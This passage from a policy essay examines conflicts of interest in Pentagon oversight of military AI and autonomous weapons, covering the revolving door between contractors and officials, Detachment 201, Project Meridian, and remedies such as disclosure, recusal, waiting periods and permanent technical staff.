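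The senior and acquisition officials were less likely than other staff to be working for these 14 companies, which is a little surprising given how much attention those officials attract. But the count leaves out smaller contractors and anyone who advised one of the 14 through a consulting firm. It also doesn't separate AI specialists from others, such as people who bought fuel.

The figures also can't show what influence former officials have. GAO would count one person whether a former programme manager persuaded the manufacturer to test its drone on more trucks or told it which questions the approvers never ask. GAO's earlier report, *Defense Contracting* (2008), came closer to measuring the risk. It found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same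 contracts they had handled in government. Even these estimates only cover opportunity, and don't establish that anyone misused it.

The conflicts of interest that are hardest to detect arise while an official is still in office. Someone who hopes to work for a drone manufacturer next year has a reason to avoid annoying it this year. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after resigning as Army secretary, and a professor at American University raised possible conflicts of interest, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. A later job doesn't show that an official favoured the company while in office, but outsiders can seldom rule it out because they don't know when the official first thought of applying.

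### Executives who take civilian posts

Several civilians who now oversee military technology came from companies that sell or finance it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, who co-founded and ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and the Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, who worked at Anduril. Feinberg can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon.

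Emil Michael, who approves such weapons before development, is a former Uber executive. Lazarus (2026) describes his career of more than two decades between Silicon Valley and American power. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, ethics filings show that he sold between $5 million and $25 million of shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 9 January 2026. By then, the Pentagon had made agreements with xAI. Gizmodo, citing The Lever, reports that Michael's disclosure on taking office also listed stock in Perplexity, a rival of Anthropic.

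These filings show that Michael had financial interests in the industry, but not that those interests affected how he treated Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth took the decisive steps in that dispute. Michael's background may also have helped him negotiate with the company. An outsider may be unable to tell a well-informed decision from a self-interested one.

### Detachment 201

The US Army commissions some technology executives as officers while they keep their civilian careers. Its Executive Innovation Corps, known as Detachment 201, swore in four as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on 13 June 2025. Three more joined a year later, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

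| Member | Joined | Background at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab; formerly OpenAI's research chief |
| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare |
| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures |
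| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | Co-founder of Facebook's AI research group; formerly at Reddit |

The technology executives who joined the Army Reserve advise senior Army leaders on subjects such as AI and cybersecurity. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that they serve at least 112 hours a year and may work remotely. That minimum is about 5% of a full-time working year, so they could keep their executive jobs.

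The conflict-of-interest rules were vague at first. In June 2025 the Army said that members of the corps would follow the same policies as other reservists and would not make purchasing decisions, according to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025). Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that they would not have to stay out of their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Its sources, nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, strongly supported bringing such people into uniform, but nearly all had concerns about how the Army had done it.

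A year later the Army described much stricter rules. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes a spokesman saying members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing suppliers. The spokesman cited existing ethics regulations, so the Army may have clarified its rules rather than changed them.

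Recusal can exclude people from the subject they know best. Sankar is one of the country's best-known suppliers of military AI software, but he can't deal with AI programmes as a reservist, according to Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer. Miller said Sankar has been very helpful on managing talent.

The rules are also easier to apply to a contract than to a strategy. The Army credits the first four members with influencing "foundational strategies for autonomous systems". A strategy that favours cheap drones with frequent software updates would help some companies and hurt others, even if no member chose a supplier. If an adviser's company makes software for such drones, the lawyers reviewing the task have to decide whether general advice affects the company's finances.

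Detachment 201 may also narrow the range of advice the Army gets. Defense One cites a Wired account that Sankar helped recruit the other three original members. People from a few technology companies may sincerely agree that the Army should buy software faster without any of them thinking to ask who will test it.

### Project Meridian

The Pentagon has also asked business leaders for advice without requiring them to leave their companies. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the technology the American military will need in future wars. Its co-directors are Musk, Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. According to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc 2026), their task is to find the weapons and technologies that troops will need and propose how to start developing, testing and fielding them. Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy and robotics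 among the fields that will change war.

Musk's and Luckey's companies already sell to the Pentagon. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) calls SpaceX the backbone of national-security launches and lists Anduril's products, including interceptors, jammers and drones that fly with crewed aircraft. SpaceX won a $4.16 billion Space Force deal in May 2026, according to *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). SpaceX and xAI also entered the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

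There is a reasonable case for asking these two, because Luckey's company builds autonomous weapons and its engineers know from experience which promises about them are realistic. Hegseth also said the project would not develop new strategies or policies. But a list of capabilities the military "must master" can steer spending for years. If the list called for drones that hunt vehicles without an operator, a later official could still reject a particular drone but would find it harder to question whether the military needed that kind of weapon.

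It is unclear which conflict rules cover the directors. Michael is to commission the work through a partner organisation, which the memo does not name. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to temporary government employees but generally not to people who work for an outside body, so whether it covers the directors depends on their formal status.

A photograph in Waldman (2026), *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*, confirms that the project held its first meeting within a week of the announcement. Its findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex. Publication should help, since rival companies and independent researchers can criticise the public report.

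They may criticise it more freely than Pentagon staff can. When SpaceX and its partners pitched a network of missile-defence satellites, one anonymous source told the Reuters reporters Stone and Taylor that officials felt they had to be "sensitive and deferential to Elon Musk". One source isn't much evidence, but such deference is a risk that ethics forms don't cover. A junior analyst could have full access to Meridian's calculations and still hesitate to tell Hegseth that his chosen advisers were wrong.

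### What a recruit from the manufacturer could tell the official

An engineer who joins the official's office from the manufacturer could explain that the labelling guide counts flatbeds as tank transporters. A government engineer with no experience of the product might take months to find this out, or might never think to ask about it. Confidentiality agreements may limit what the recruit can reveal, but the recruit will still know which records a careful developer keeps.

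The armed forces also learn things from these experts that aren't in any contract. Miller said that the first members of Detachment 201 helped the Army work out how to place software developers with operational units and how to apply methods from self-driving cars to robots in the air and at sea. GAO also found that the Pentagon communicates better with contractors that employ its former staff.

It is hard to predict how experts will act just from knowing that they changed employers. Enthoven had done research for the Air Force before he joined McNamara's Pentagon, and McNamara's deputy had been a lawyer for General Dynamics, but an observer could not have told from this how either man would treat his former client.

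### Less independence can still mean better oversight

The simplified version of Feaver's model roughly shows the trade-off. As before, somebody reads half the files, and the programme office loses 10 if the official finds out that it reused old trials. A recruit from the manufacturer recognises a bad file as often as any other expert, but may not report it. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × the chance of recognising a bad file × the chance of reporting it × 10.

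| Who reads the files | Recognises a bad file | Reports it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay official | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Independent engineer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Recruit who reports half of what they find | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Recruit who reports a fifth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these invented numbers, the recruit does better than the lay official as long as the recruit reports more than a quarter of what they recognise. So an overseer with no other expert might reasonably hire someone with divided loyalties.

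The averages don't show two dangers, though. A recruit could report every minor fault but keep quiet about the one that would lose the manufacturer the sale. The official may also become less careful after hiring an expert. A lay official who knows they can't judge the file might order new trials on trucks, but might simply sign if they have an adviser they trust.

Hiring several people from the same company adds less protection than it seems to. If two reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of spotting the truck errors, at least one will spot them 84% of the time. If both learned the same habits from the manufacturer and miss the same faults, the chance stays at 60%, even if both are honest.

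The effect of moving the twenty engineers to a Pentagon office therefore depends partly on whether they expect to return to the manufacturer. If they plan to go back next year, civilian leaders gain their knowledge, but the engineers keep some of the manufacturer's incentives. An engineer who has left for good might be a franker critic than an officer who has spent a career in the service that wants the drone.

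### What conflict rules can and can't do

Disclosure reveals an interest only to those who can see the filings. Journalists could write about Michael's shares because his filings were public. Detachment 201's forms are confidential, so the public has to trust the Army's lawyers to review them properly. For two years after they leave, officials who held certain posts must get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a contractor. But in *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the Pentagon's database of these opinions incomplete, deeply flawed and secret.

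Older disclosure rules also had gaps. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found that the rules exempted about 20% of the former mid- and high-level staff it studied because they did not work for major contractors. Even complete disclosure only identifies who might have a reason to leave out the truck errors, so someone still has to find them.

Recusal works best when the interest is narrow and the office is large. If an office has three AI specialists and one used to work for the manufacturer, recusing that specialist removes a third of the office's AI expertise, and probably the most relevant part. A better rule might let that specialist explain the software to colleagues but not write the assessment or recommend approval, though the colleagues would have to know enough to notice an evasive explanation.

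Waiting periods limit how quickly a former official can profit from a government job. Under a 1996 law, some former officials must, in certain circumstances, wait a year before accepting pay from a contractor. GAO also describes a permanent ban on former employees trying to influence their old agency about a project they worked on. If the manufacturer retrains its drone every three months, an official's knowledge of the software would be four versions old after a year's wait, though friendships with former colleagues would probably last longer. *DOD Revolving Door*, a follow-up GAO published in 1990, reported that an earlier employment ban had stopped few people from joining contractors.

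Longer waits before returning to industry would reduce the temptation further, but could also discourage good engineers from entering government. An engineer who can't return for three years would give up the difference in salary, and their skills would also go out of date.

### Engineers who stay

Permanent technical staff reduce the need for these rules. They can remember what the manufacturer promised about the last version and check whether the new one delivers it. When the American and British defence ministries lost such engineers earlier, they became dependent on people whose work they were supposed to judge. Johansen and Kruck note that a state can also control private experts by building good relations with them, so that they come to identify with its interests. But good relations can also lead officials to identify with the company.

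Permanent staff can fall behind the technology or grow attached to a weapon they have supported for years. Temporary postings can help them keep up with the technology. Defense One mentions a Pentagon programme, Training With Industry, that sends service members to companies such as Amazon and FedEx and then returns them to their units. A civilian engineer could do the same at an AI company, preferably one that doesn't make the weapon the engineer supports.

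For the drone, the official could combine the two. Before anyone from the manufacturer joined the office, a permanent engineer would decide which tests the file must contain. The recruit would then help interpret the results. If the recruit argued that the truck test was unnecessary, the official would at least know that someone with no stake in the sale had asked for it.
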